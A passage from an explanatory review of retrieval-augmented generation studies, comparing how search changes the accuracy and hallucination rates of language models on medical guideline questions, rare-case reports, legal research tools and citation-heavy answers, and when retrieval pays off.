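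| Model | Accuracy, closed-book | Accuracy, with guideline | Gain | Answers with a hallucination, closed-book | Answers with a hallucination, with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 | 36% | 4% |

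The average gain in accuracy was 0.64 points. The gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek could be due to chance, though these models also had less room to improve. The share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 42% to 4% on average. A hallucination here is an invented detail or a claim that contradicts the reference answer or established knowledge.

The paired test shows that much of the gap between products was unrelated to the guideline. GPT-5 with the guideline scored 0.83 points higher on the judge's scale than the average of the four open models without it. GPT-5 already led them by 0.53 points closed-book, so retrieval added only 0.30 points, a little over a third of the gap. Mistral gained three times as much from the same documents.

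The search returned the right section of the guideline among its five passages for 92% of the questions. When the researchers gave DeepSeek exactly the right section, its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96 and its hallucinations disappeared.

### How far to trust the ratings

The experts' ratings were a weak check. Before the second round, the researchers deleted all citations to hide which answers had used the guideline, but the experts still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their average score for the GPT-5 product also rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between rounds. The judge's scores agreed closely with the experts', but Vollmer and colleagues point out that the judge may share the experts' bias.

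The hallucination rates are uncertain too. In the first round, the experts found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's closed-book answers, while the judge, using nearly the same definition, later found them in 36%. The experts also found hallucinations in 7.3% of the answers GPT-5 gave with the guideline in that round, a higher rate than for three of the four models without documents. In the second round, the experts' overall rate was close to the judge's. Some closed-book answers may also have been counted as hallucinations because they followed another country's guideline where it differs from the German one.

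Vollmer and colleagues put most weight on measures computed from the search logs, such as the 92%. These measures involve no opinion, but they show only that the search worked and that the answers' citations can be traced. The evidence that accuracy improved still comes from the ratings. The judge did not simply reward longer answers, since retrieval cut their average length from 484 words to 264, and the gain was still 0.48 points after adjusting for length. The fall in hallucinations also seems too large for a moderate bias to explain.

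### Stroke guidelines and a Swedish exam

An older and weaker model gained more from retrieval in Vach, Gliem and colleagues' *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025). The researchers wrote 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on narrowed carotid arteries and one on acute stroke. Two specialists classed each answer as correct, inaccurate (incomplete or slightly mistaken but unlikely to lead to harm) or wrong.

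| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, closed-book | 17 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with retrieval | 49 | 23 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, with retrieval | 48 | 22 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with retrieval | 55 | 17 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with retrieval | 60 | 16 | 9 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%. The other three models had no closed-book test, so their scores don't show what retrieval added. The differences between the four systems with retrieval could be due to chance.

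Those four systems gave 50 wrong answers, and Vach and colleagues traced 40 of them to the search. Some passages confused surgery with stenting, two treatments for a narrowed artery, and some tables had become unreadable when software extracted the text. Eight wrong answers came from misreading a good passage, such as one that gave an age threshold for an operation. The other two came from badly phrased questions. The researchers did not trace the causes of the 78 inaccurate answers.

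Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) report in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.15% to 65.57% on 488 questions from Swedish medical exams. They advise caution about this result because they made the benchmark, so they knew the questions and could choose documents to suit them.

The closed-book score may also understate how many questions Gemini answered correctly. Moëll and colleagues marked any answer in the wrong format as wrong, even if only the letter of the option was missing. If the retrieval prompt made Gemini follow the format more often, part of the gain came from formatting rather than better medical answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.66% on the exam without any documents.

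### Rare cases outside the guidelines

Guidelines don't cover every patient. For unusual ones, doctors sometimes consult case reports, which are articles about how a particular patient was diagnosed or treated. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, turned such reports into a benchmark of 639 questions:

1. GPT-5.2 identifies what made a report worth publishing, such as a new use of a drug. It then writes a question that describes the patient up to that point and asks for the next step.
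2. Claude 4 Opus rewrites the question without changing the answer. It alters details such as the patient's age, replaces medical terms with equivalents and adds unrelated illnesses.
3. Physicians rate each question and answer, and the researchers keep only those that seem realistic and medically sound.

The corpus contains 53,617 case reports, including those the questions are based on. The table shows each model's accuracy closed-book, with one to five reports from the best retriever (the embedding model BGE-large), and with the source report supplied directly.

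| Model | Closed-book | 1 report | 3 reports | 5 reports | Source report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| o4-mini | 51.8% | 73.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 84.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 84.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | 48.2% | 71.0% | 76.1% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 71.8% | 74.3% | 76.7% | 86.5% |
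| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 72.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3-Med42 70B (medical) | 42.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% | – | 78.1% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 37.6% | 63.1% | 47.6% | – | 76.1% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 37.1% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 59.8% | 78.7% |

Retrieval raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 26 points on these questions, about as much as it helped most of the weaker models, because GPT-5.2 had missed 44% of them closed-book. On medical exams, the strongest models often gained little from retrieval. Extra reports hurt the two medical models whose context windows hold only 8,000 tokens. A report averages about 2,700 tokens, so three fill the window, and OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell from 63% with one report to 48% with three.

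BGE-large ranked the source report first for 64% of the questions and in the top five for 83%. The figures for BM25 were 56% and 73%, but GPT-5.2 scored only two points lower with BM25's top five reports than with BGE-large's. Either GPT-5.2 could already answer many of the questions for which BM25 missed the source, or the other reports BM25 retrieved helped. A version of o4-mini that ran its own searches scored 53.5%, much worse than ordinary retrieval.

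GPT-5.2 missed 10% of the questions even with the source report in the prompt, but not every miss was a medical error. For one patient with a bleeding artery, the reference answer was to arrange emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. A model recommended angiography followed by embolisation, which blocks the bleeding vessel, and its answer counted as wrong because it went beyond the next step. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading models, over 40% of the errors came from doing a different task from the one set.

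A case report records what one team did, and another choice might have been just as good. GPT-5.2 also judged the answers, including its own. Physicians agreed with 93 of 100 verdicts, so the grading is unlikely to explain the large gains from retrieval, but it could explain small differences between models.

### French opinions on drugs

The Transparency Committee of HAS, the French health authority, publishes opinions that affect whether the state reimburses medicines. In *Specialized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus a Standalone Large Language Model*, Lamarsalle, De Oliveira and colleagues had Mistral Medium 3.5 answer ten questions about these opinions, with and without a search of about 6,000 of them. They ran each question ten times per method, and another model scored from 0 to 100 how faithfully the answers matched prepared references.

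The average score rose from 7.6 to 44.8. The system scored about 71 to 76 on questions that specific opinions could answer. It did worse on questions that required counting across many opinions. For those, the researchers suggest querying a database of details about each document.

The sixfold figure is so high partly because the closed-book score was close to zero. Another measure, the share of expected key terms in the answers, rose only from 53.5% to 72.0%. The test also used only ten questions, and repeating them doesn't make the set more representative.

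The study is a conference abstract from November 2026, so it gives few details of the questions or the scoring. Three of its four authors work at two companies in Lyon, HEALSTRA and DALI, and the fourth is an independent researcher. According to Lyonbiopole, a regional health-industry network, DALI analyses health data for manufacturers and public agencies, and its chief executive is Martin Prodel, one of the four authors.

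### When the questions come from the documents

In four of these five studies, the researchers wrote the questions from the documents, and in the Swedish study they could choose documents to fit the questions. The corpus is therefore almost certain to contain the answer, which real users cannot count on. Questions written from a document also tend to repeat its words, which makes the document easier to find.

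Lee, Chang and Toutanova described the problem with wording in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), before RAG became common. BM25 was good enough for questions whose writers already knew the answer, but when people were seeking the answer, a trained retriever led to correct answers 6 to 19 percentage points more often than BM25 did.

This casts doubt on a second experiment by Vach and colleagues, in which a language model wrote 384 questions, each from one passage of the stroke guidelines. BM25 returned the right passage in its top five for 82% of the questions, and the best embedding model for 78%. BM25's small lead could easily disappear with doctors' own questions.

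Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared generated questions with human ones on four collections, two of them internal to a software company. Retrieval-augmented systems consistently scored lower on the human questions. A single passage was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not a human one. Generated questions were still useful for choosing search settings, such as the number of passages to retrieve, because the settings ranked in much the same order on both kinds of question. Generated questions were unreliable for choosing between language models.

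In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) found that even the choice of search method can go wrong. They built a chatbot for a Warsaw university faculty and tested its search with 1,851 generated questions and 322 from students.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| No fixed page contains the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in top five, embeddings | 85% | 55% |
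| Right page in top five, embeddings and BM25 | 90% | 53% |

Adding BM25 helped with the long generated questions but not with short ones such as "Timetable?", and it made the search slower. The last two rows leave out the students' questions that no fixed page answers. If we include those, the better search found the right page for only about 28% of the students' questions. A system that always returned the five most requested pages would have done equally well.

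Students in a survey may write shorter questions than doctors at work, so the gap in medicine could be smaller. But none of the guideline studies measured it.

### When the document is the authority

Many professional questions are about a particular document. A German surgeon may have to follow the German guideline, and a company arguing for reimbursement needs to know what the committee wrote. A closed-book answer based on some other good source would not help either. A test in which the document defines the right answer is realistic for such users.

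Vollmer and colleagues call it "unsurprising" that a model given a guideline does better on questions about that guideline. They think the useful findings are the extent to which the gain varies between models and readers' ability to trace each recommendation to its source. They expect traceability to remain a benefit even if later models memorise more guidelines.

This is a good reason to give the model the guideline, but not to write the questions from it. A surgeon may use different words from the guideline, ask about a patient it doesn't cover, or need help finding out which guideline applies. Vollmer and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the questions matters. The average gain was 1.11 points on 25 extra questions selected from the guideline's recommendations, compared with 0.64 on the original 50, which experts had designed to cover the main clinical decisions. The two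 sets may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

Retrieval also doesn't help in every specialty. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, covers only one retrieval system, which was easier to use than a model alone but no more accurate.

### Fairer ways to test

The most direct safeguard is to collect questions from people who don't know the answers. For Clark, Choi and colleagues' *TyDi QA* (2020), a test in 11 languages, each writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that the text didn't answer. Someone shown "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched for an article that might answer the question. Depending on the language, 46% to 82% of the questions had no answer in that article, so the test also measures whether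 a system can recognise when the answer is missing.

A hospital could do this on a small scale. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, in addition to generated ones, and deciding in advance what the system should do when the documents don't contain the answer.

If real questions aren't available, one group of people can choose the questions and another the documents. Tarabanis and colleagues' cardiology study came close to this by pairing questions from an existing exam programme with standard textbooks and guidelines. For questions about rare cases, researchers could remove each question's source report from the corpus and leave the rest, because a doctor treating an unusual patient has no published report on that patient and has to learn from similar cases.

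Vollmer and colleagues compared each model with and without retrieval, which separates the effect of retrieval from differences between products but doesn't make the questions more realistic. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, recommend also measuring accuracy closed-book and with the correct documents supplied. The difference is roughly the most that a perfect search could add. On three popular question sets, GPT-5 answered 50%, 63% and 75% of questions correctly closed-book, and the correct documents added only 34, 20 and 18 percentage points. Such tests can make retrieval look less useful than it would be on unfamiliar material.

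Liu and colleagues solve this by replacing the people and places in each question and its documents with unfamiliar ones, which cut GPT-5's closed-book accuracy to between 1% and 14%. The new questions are better for comparing search systems but much less useful for deciding whether a model needs retrieval at all, because the model has almost no correct closed-book answers that a bad passage could turn into wrong ones.

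## Long answers with citations in law and research

With web search, a good model can answer almost any short factual question. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, whose questions each have one short, undisputed answer. About 3% of the questions are probably faulty, so scores can't go much higher.

Long answers with citations are much less reliable. Fan and colleagues asked models for such answers on law, research and medicine, then checked the claims against the cited sources. About 30% of the claims failed this check even with the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Search largely stopped the model from citing sources that don't exist, but the model still often cited real sources for claims they don't contain.

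### One answer, many claims

A SimpleQA question tests one claim, while a page of legal or medical advice may contain twenty. If each claim is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims is entirely right with probability *p*^*n*. When *p* is 95.1%, that probability is 60% for ten claims and 37% for twenty.

Errors tend to cluster because one misunderstanding can lead to several false claims, so more answers would be free of errors than the formula predicts. Even so, in Kim and colleagues' medical study, about a third of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one false statement, although well over 90% of its statements were true.

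Some studies of long answers measure the failure rate per claim and others per answer, so a rate of 17% in one study may not be better than 30% in another. If each claim has an independent 30% chance of failing, 83% of answers with five claims will contain at least one failure.

Citations can also fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the citation has incorrect details or points to a source that doesn't exist, such as a CDC report that was never published. In a content failure, the source exists but doesn't support the claim, as when an answer cites the WHO for the CDC's dose of ceftriaxone.

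Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model's answer about SimpleQA cited the right paper with the right details, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time. A reader who only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed the error.

### Three legal research tools

Lawyers need citations more than most professionals do, and courts have punished several lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. In 2023 and early 2024, the two dominant US legal research companies released RAG chatbots and promoted them as a solution. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations to nearly zero.

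*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large databases of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-4 Turbo closed-book and told it to cite case law and to hedge only when necessary.

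They used 202 questions of four types.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A question from a bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| Recall of a fact | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a 1994 case |
| False premise | 22 | A question that assumes it is theft to block the light to somebody's solar panels |

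Magesh and colleagues registered the questions publicly before the test, which prevented them from choosing questions because the tools had failed on them. They then read every response and put it into one of three groups:

- An accurate response is correct, and relevant legal documents support its main propositions.
- An incomplete response either declines to answer or is correct but gives no source for its main propositions.
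- A hallucinated response is either incorrect, meaning that it contains a false statement, or misgrounded, meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support its main propositions or doesn't apply.

Magesh and colleagues use a stricter test of grounding than most. They count an answer as misgrounded if it faithfully summarises a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction, because a lawyer couldn't rely on it. The same answer would be grounded in the usual sense.

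The table gives the results as shares of all the questions, except in the last two columns. The average length leaves out refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated ÷ (accurate + hallucinated) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 words |

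All three tools hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions than GPT-4 did. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer, which probably reflects its limited collection. Direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI combined a low hallucination rate with a high share of accurate answers.

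The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool seems to have used GPT-4 too, but with the company's own prompts and processing. The instruction not to hedge may also have made GPT-4 answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

Westlaw's hallucination rate is probably higher partly because its answers are longer. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote 350 words instead of 219, about 31% of its complete answers would contain a hallucination, compared with 21% now and 44% for Westlaw. Length could explain a little under half of the gap. It can't explain the errors of Ask Practical Law AI, whose answers were the shortest.

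The tools hallucinated frequently on the ordinary kinds of questions lawyers ask every day, and slightly more often on questions about a particular place or time. They were most accurate on questions with a false premise, partly because the researchers also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

Grading such answers takes legal judgement. A fourth evaluator independently graded 48 responses and agreed with the original label 85% of the time. Such disagreements don't easily explain the large gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, but a gap of a few points would mean little. The figures describe products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test.

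### How a real case becomes a wrong answer

The tools sometimes invented law. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. More often, the tools cited a real case but described it incorrectly.

Several answers stated the opposite of what the cited court had decided. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the lost money. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck it down.

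Other errors came from confusing the parties and courts in a case. A judge's opinion usually describes each side's arguments and the lower courts' rulings before giving the judge's conclusion. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court quoted the company's announcement that it would recognise players' rights to content they made in the game Second Life. Westlaw's tool attributed this view to the court itself. It also produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

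Better matching of words or meaning would not prevent most of these errors, because the retrieved passage may well contain the proposition in the answer. Whether that proposition is the law depends on who stated it, which court decided the case and what happened afterwards. This information may be elsewhere in the opinion or in a later case. A model may also have learned a general rule so thoroughly that it overlooks an exception in the retrieved text.

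Poor search can lead to a wrong answer. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. It probably matched the query closely because the plaintiff is named William Luther and the order uses the word "judge" nine times. A different judge wrote the order, and almost nobody had cited it.

This answer fits the advertisement in a narrow sense, because its citation links to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also fit it.

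### Testing cited answers in four fields

HalluHard, from Fan and colleagues, is a later and broader benchmark. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' set. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write the research questions from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, and the medical questions from published guidelines.

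Each test is a short conversation. The model answers the opening question, then two follow-up questions that another model writes in response to what it has said. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the text. For law, research and medicine, software then checks a sample of the claims:

1. A language model picks out individual claims, each with the source cited for it.
2. The software searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds, and downloads full pages and PDFs where necessary.
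3. It selects the most relevant parts of these documents, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judging model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

A claim fails if its reference or its content fails, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. To save money, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field.

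Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, installation commands and functions that don't exist. It marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds one, which makes the coding rate a share of answers rather than of claims.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding (share of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |
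| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, with thinking and search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate across the four fields, from 60% to 30%. In the three fields where the rate is a percentage of claims, Opus 4.5's average fell from 71% to 31%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 61% to 46%.

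Without search, Opus 4.5 had to cite sources from memory, and a true claim counted as a failure if its citation was wrong. The 84% closed-book rate for research therefore doesn't mean that 84% of what the model wrote was false. A closed-book model that gave no citations might have made far fewer mistakes, but readers would have had no sources to check.

Search helped most on research and medicine, where closed-book rates were highest. In law, it lowered Opus 4.5's rate by 12 points but did not help GPT-5.2, whose rate rose slightly, possibly by chance. More thinking seemed to help GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its rate in law was 46% with no thinking, 34% at the default setting and 26% at the highest. The trend was uneven, since the lowest thinking setting gave 29%. Opus 4.5's rate hardly changed with effort.

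The difference between fields may arise because well-known cases appear on many websites, so models can cite them from memory more reliably than they can cite research papers. Free web pages may also be a weaker source for law than the databases that lawyers pay for. Fan and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

In coding, search halved GPT-5.2's rate but slightly raised Opus 4.5's. A model may not look up a function when it has high confidence in the name, and invented functions were more common than invented packages.

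### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference failed. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose source is real but doesn't support them. The last column shows how often a claim was supported when its source was real.

| Model | All failures | Reference failed | Real source, content failed | Supported, if the source was real |
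|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2, with thinking and search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 76% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models, in many cases by replacing a false reference with a real one. But for GPT-5.2, it barely changed the share of claims that misdescribed a real source. About half the claims with real sources still went beyond what the source contained.

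With search, the models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones take more work to find. A reader who only checked whether each source existed would have caught 37% of GPT-5.2's failures and 46% of Opus 4.5's when the models answered without search, but 12% and 24% when they used it.

Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to get right because many web pages repeat them, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. This fits the earlier evidence on rare facts. Search doesn't always solve the problem, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the search results. A model may then have only the title and an excerpt, but still write as if it had the full text.

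Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in content failures. If so, Opus 4.5's lower failure rate doesn't prove that it reads papers more carefully. An encyclopedia page is easier to open and summarise, but a researcher may need the original study.

### How strict the judge is

Two postgraduates checked the claims in ten research answers by hand. They agreed about content on 92.5% of claims, and the automatic judge matched their shared verdict on 87.9%. In law, a person who reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content.

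An older checking method that reads only the excerpts on a search results page did worse, with 81.8% agreement on content. It rejected a claim about particle physics because the excerpts showed only that the cited review was about the right subject. The new judge opened the review and found the passage that supported the claim.

Some failures are trivial. The judge rejected a reference to pages 637–644 of a journal because the article ends on page 645, although a human reader had accepted it. Under its instructions, the judge also marks a partly supported claim as unsupported. In one answer, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to ask struggling students questions instead of solving problems for them, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge failed the claim because the book doesn't contain those questions, though a teacher would probably have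 found the citation helpful.

The judge can also be too lenient. It accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that a model had attributed to a case about the name "Fish-Fri", but the human reviewer found that the court had never stated the rule. Claims also don't count as failures when the judge couldn't open their sources, which may hide errors about paywalled material.

Magesh and colleagues refused to let AI tools grade legal answers, because adherence to authority matters so much in law. HalluHard's AI judge makes a much larger test feasible, but it checks only whether the cited case contains the rule, not whether the rule is still in force. An accurate summary of an overruled decision could therefore pass in HalluHard and fail in Magesh and colleagues' test.

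For these reasons, large differences between the rates are more informative than the exact rates. A model whose rate fell from 84% to 30% under the same judge clearly improved, but that doesn't mean 30% of its statements were false.

### Obscure subjects and follow-up questions

Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. To study obscure subjects directly, Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions. Some asked about real but little-known artworks and papers, such as one that asked for the digital identifier of a paper with only six citations. Others used the same wording but asked about works the researchers had made up.

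The models declined to answer more often when the work didn't exist and answered wrongly more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that a model may have seen traces of an obscure paper in training, enough to make it seem familiar but not to supply the details. An invented title leaves no such traces. A model that correctly rejects fake papers may therefore still be unreliable about the obscure papers that specialists use.

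The coding questions show a similar pattern. GPT-5's answers contained a hallucination 29% of the time for Python, which is very widely used, and 62% of the time for Elixir, which is much less common. The gap was far smaller for GPT-5.2 with thinking, whose rates were 30% for Python and 35% for Elixir.

Errors also became more common as conversations continued, in every field except coding. The model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, so a false reference in the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. In the research conversations, GPT-5 repeated 5% of its incorrect first-turn references in later turns, and GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 20%. Most wrong references were therefore new, but a user can prevent the repeated ones by correcting the first answer before asking for more.

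By contrast, coding conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to a single function or bug, which left less room for invention.

### Systems built on a scientific library

A search limited to good papers might support a long answer better than a search of the open web. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Expert evaluation of LLM world models*, tested this in research on cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures for a superconductor. Experts selected 1,726 papers and wrote 67 questions, then evaluated answers from six systems, including commercial closed models and a custom RAG system that could retrieve images as well as text.

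The experts assessed whether each answer was factually comprehensive, concise, supported by evidence and balanced between competing views, and how relevant any images were. The RAG systems that used the curated papers did better than the existing closed models on the main criteria, especially comprehensiveness and supporting evidence.

In Kim and colleagues' study of medical questions, by contrast, retrieval made long answers slightly less complete. The results most likely differ because the physicists built a collection around a single field, while the medical searches often failed to find the information needed.

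Guo and colleagues' study compares complete systems, so it doesn't show how much a given model gained from the papers. Some of the advantage could come from other differences, such as the underlying model or the instructions. The study also tested retrieval after experts had done much of the work of finding the literature, and a researcher new to a field wouldn't have a list like their 1,726 papers.

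*OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system for science more generally, which combines a large store of papers with retrievers trained on scientific text. After drafting an answer, the model writes feedback on it, retrieves more passages where needed and revises. The developers also used the system's drafts, feedback and final answers to train a small open model with 8 billion parameters.

After drafting an answer, a model can search again to find sources for paragraphs that lack them. This can turn up evidence that a single search before drafting might miss, because the evidence a claim needs may not be clear until the claim is written. But the closest match may cover the same subject without supporting the claim, in which case the revision would replace a missing citation with an incorrect one. If the same model then checks the citation, it may repeat the misreading that caused the error.

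### When a citation helps the reader

A citation makes a claim easier to check, since the reader doesn't have to search for the evidence. It can also make the claim look already checked. Magesh and colleagues consider a misleading citation to a real case potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the error is harder to spot. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking up its name, which takes seconds, but has to read the opinion of a real case to discover that the court decided the opposite of what was claimed.

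Suppose 30 of the 100 claims in a set of answers are unsupported. If the answers have citations, a reader who checks 20 claims at random will find about six of the unsupported ones and miss 24. Without citations, a more suspicious reader might look up 40 claims and miss only about 18. Citations therefore reduce the number of unsupported claims that readers miss only if easier checking leads them to check more claims than they would without citations.

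Checking every claim is rarely practical. The two postgraduates who reviewed ten research answers for Fan and colleagues needed about ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. Longer answers take more time to check, so adding detail to make an answer look thorough also makes it harder to verify. It usually makes more sense to check the few claims on which a decision depends, and to read the relevant part of each source instead of only confirming that the source exists.

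The way a product displays its sources can make errors harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool give rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software added citations after generating the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to keep such cases out of the citations also kept readers from seeing the warning that a claim relied on one.

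A claim can be wrong even when the cited source supports it. In a trial before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI what standard courts apply to abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis showed a positive marker beside the citation, so a lawyer who followed the link would have found a case that appeared to confirm the answer.

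## Deciding when to look something up and when to decline

For each question, a system has to decide whether to search and whether to answer. Both decisions depend on how likely the model is to be right. Most models' confidence estimates distinguish safer answers from riskier ones to some extent, but the estimates are usually too high. Models with search tools also often keep searching for answers that don't exist.

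Some newer methods make a model assess the retrieved text before relying on it. On medical exam questions, ordinary retrieval lowered scores by about ten points compared with no retrieval, while one of these methods raised them by two to six points over the same baseline. These tests used small models.

### The break-even for a single question

The break-even point derived earlier for a set of questions also applies to a single question. If the model has a chance *k* of answering a particular question correctly closed-book, retrieval changes that chance to *k*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *k*)*b*, which is higher than *k* only if *k* is below *b* / (*b* + *h*).

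A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore search in a setting like Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' general-knowledge test, where the break-even was 73–80%, but answer from memory in one like Buskila's medical comparison, where it was just under 50%. Nobody knows *k* for a new question, so the system has to estimate it.

### Popularity as a guide

An early method estimated *k* from how well known the question's subject is. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, 14,000 questions about facts such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects, where a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a retriever beat the much larger GPT-3 without one. On popular subjects, retrieval could lower GPT-3's accuracy.

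The table shows what happened to GPT-3's answers when the prompt included the top paragraph from an embedding search.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% | 49% |

These figures give *b* = 17/66 (0.26) and *h* = 10/34 (0.29), so the break-even is 47%. GPT-3 answered only 34% of the questions correctly closed-book, and retrieving for every question raised this to 41%. Choosing the better of the two answers each time would have given 51%.

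Mallen and colleagues tested a simple rule of retrieving only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold. They used questions with known answers to choose a separate threshold for each type of fact. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects. This version answered 46.5% of all questions correctly, about five points more than any method that treated every question alike. Skipping unnecessary searches also halved the cost of using GPT-3. Small models gained little from the rule because they needed retrieval for almost every question.

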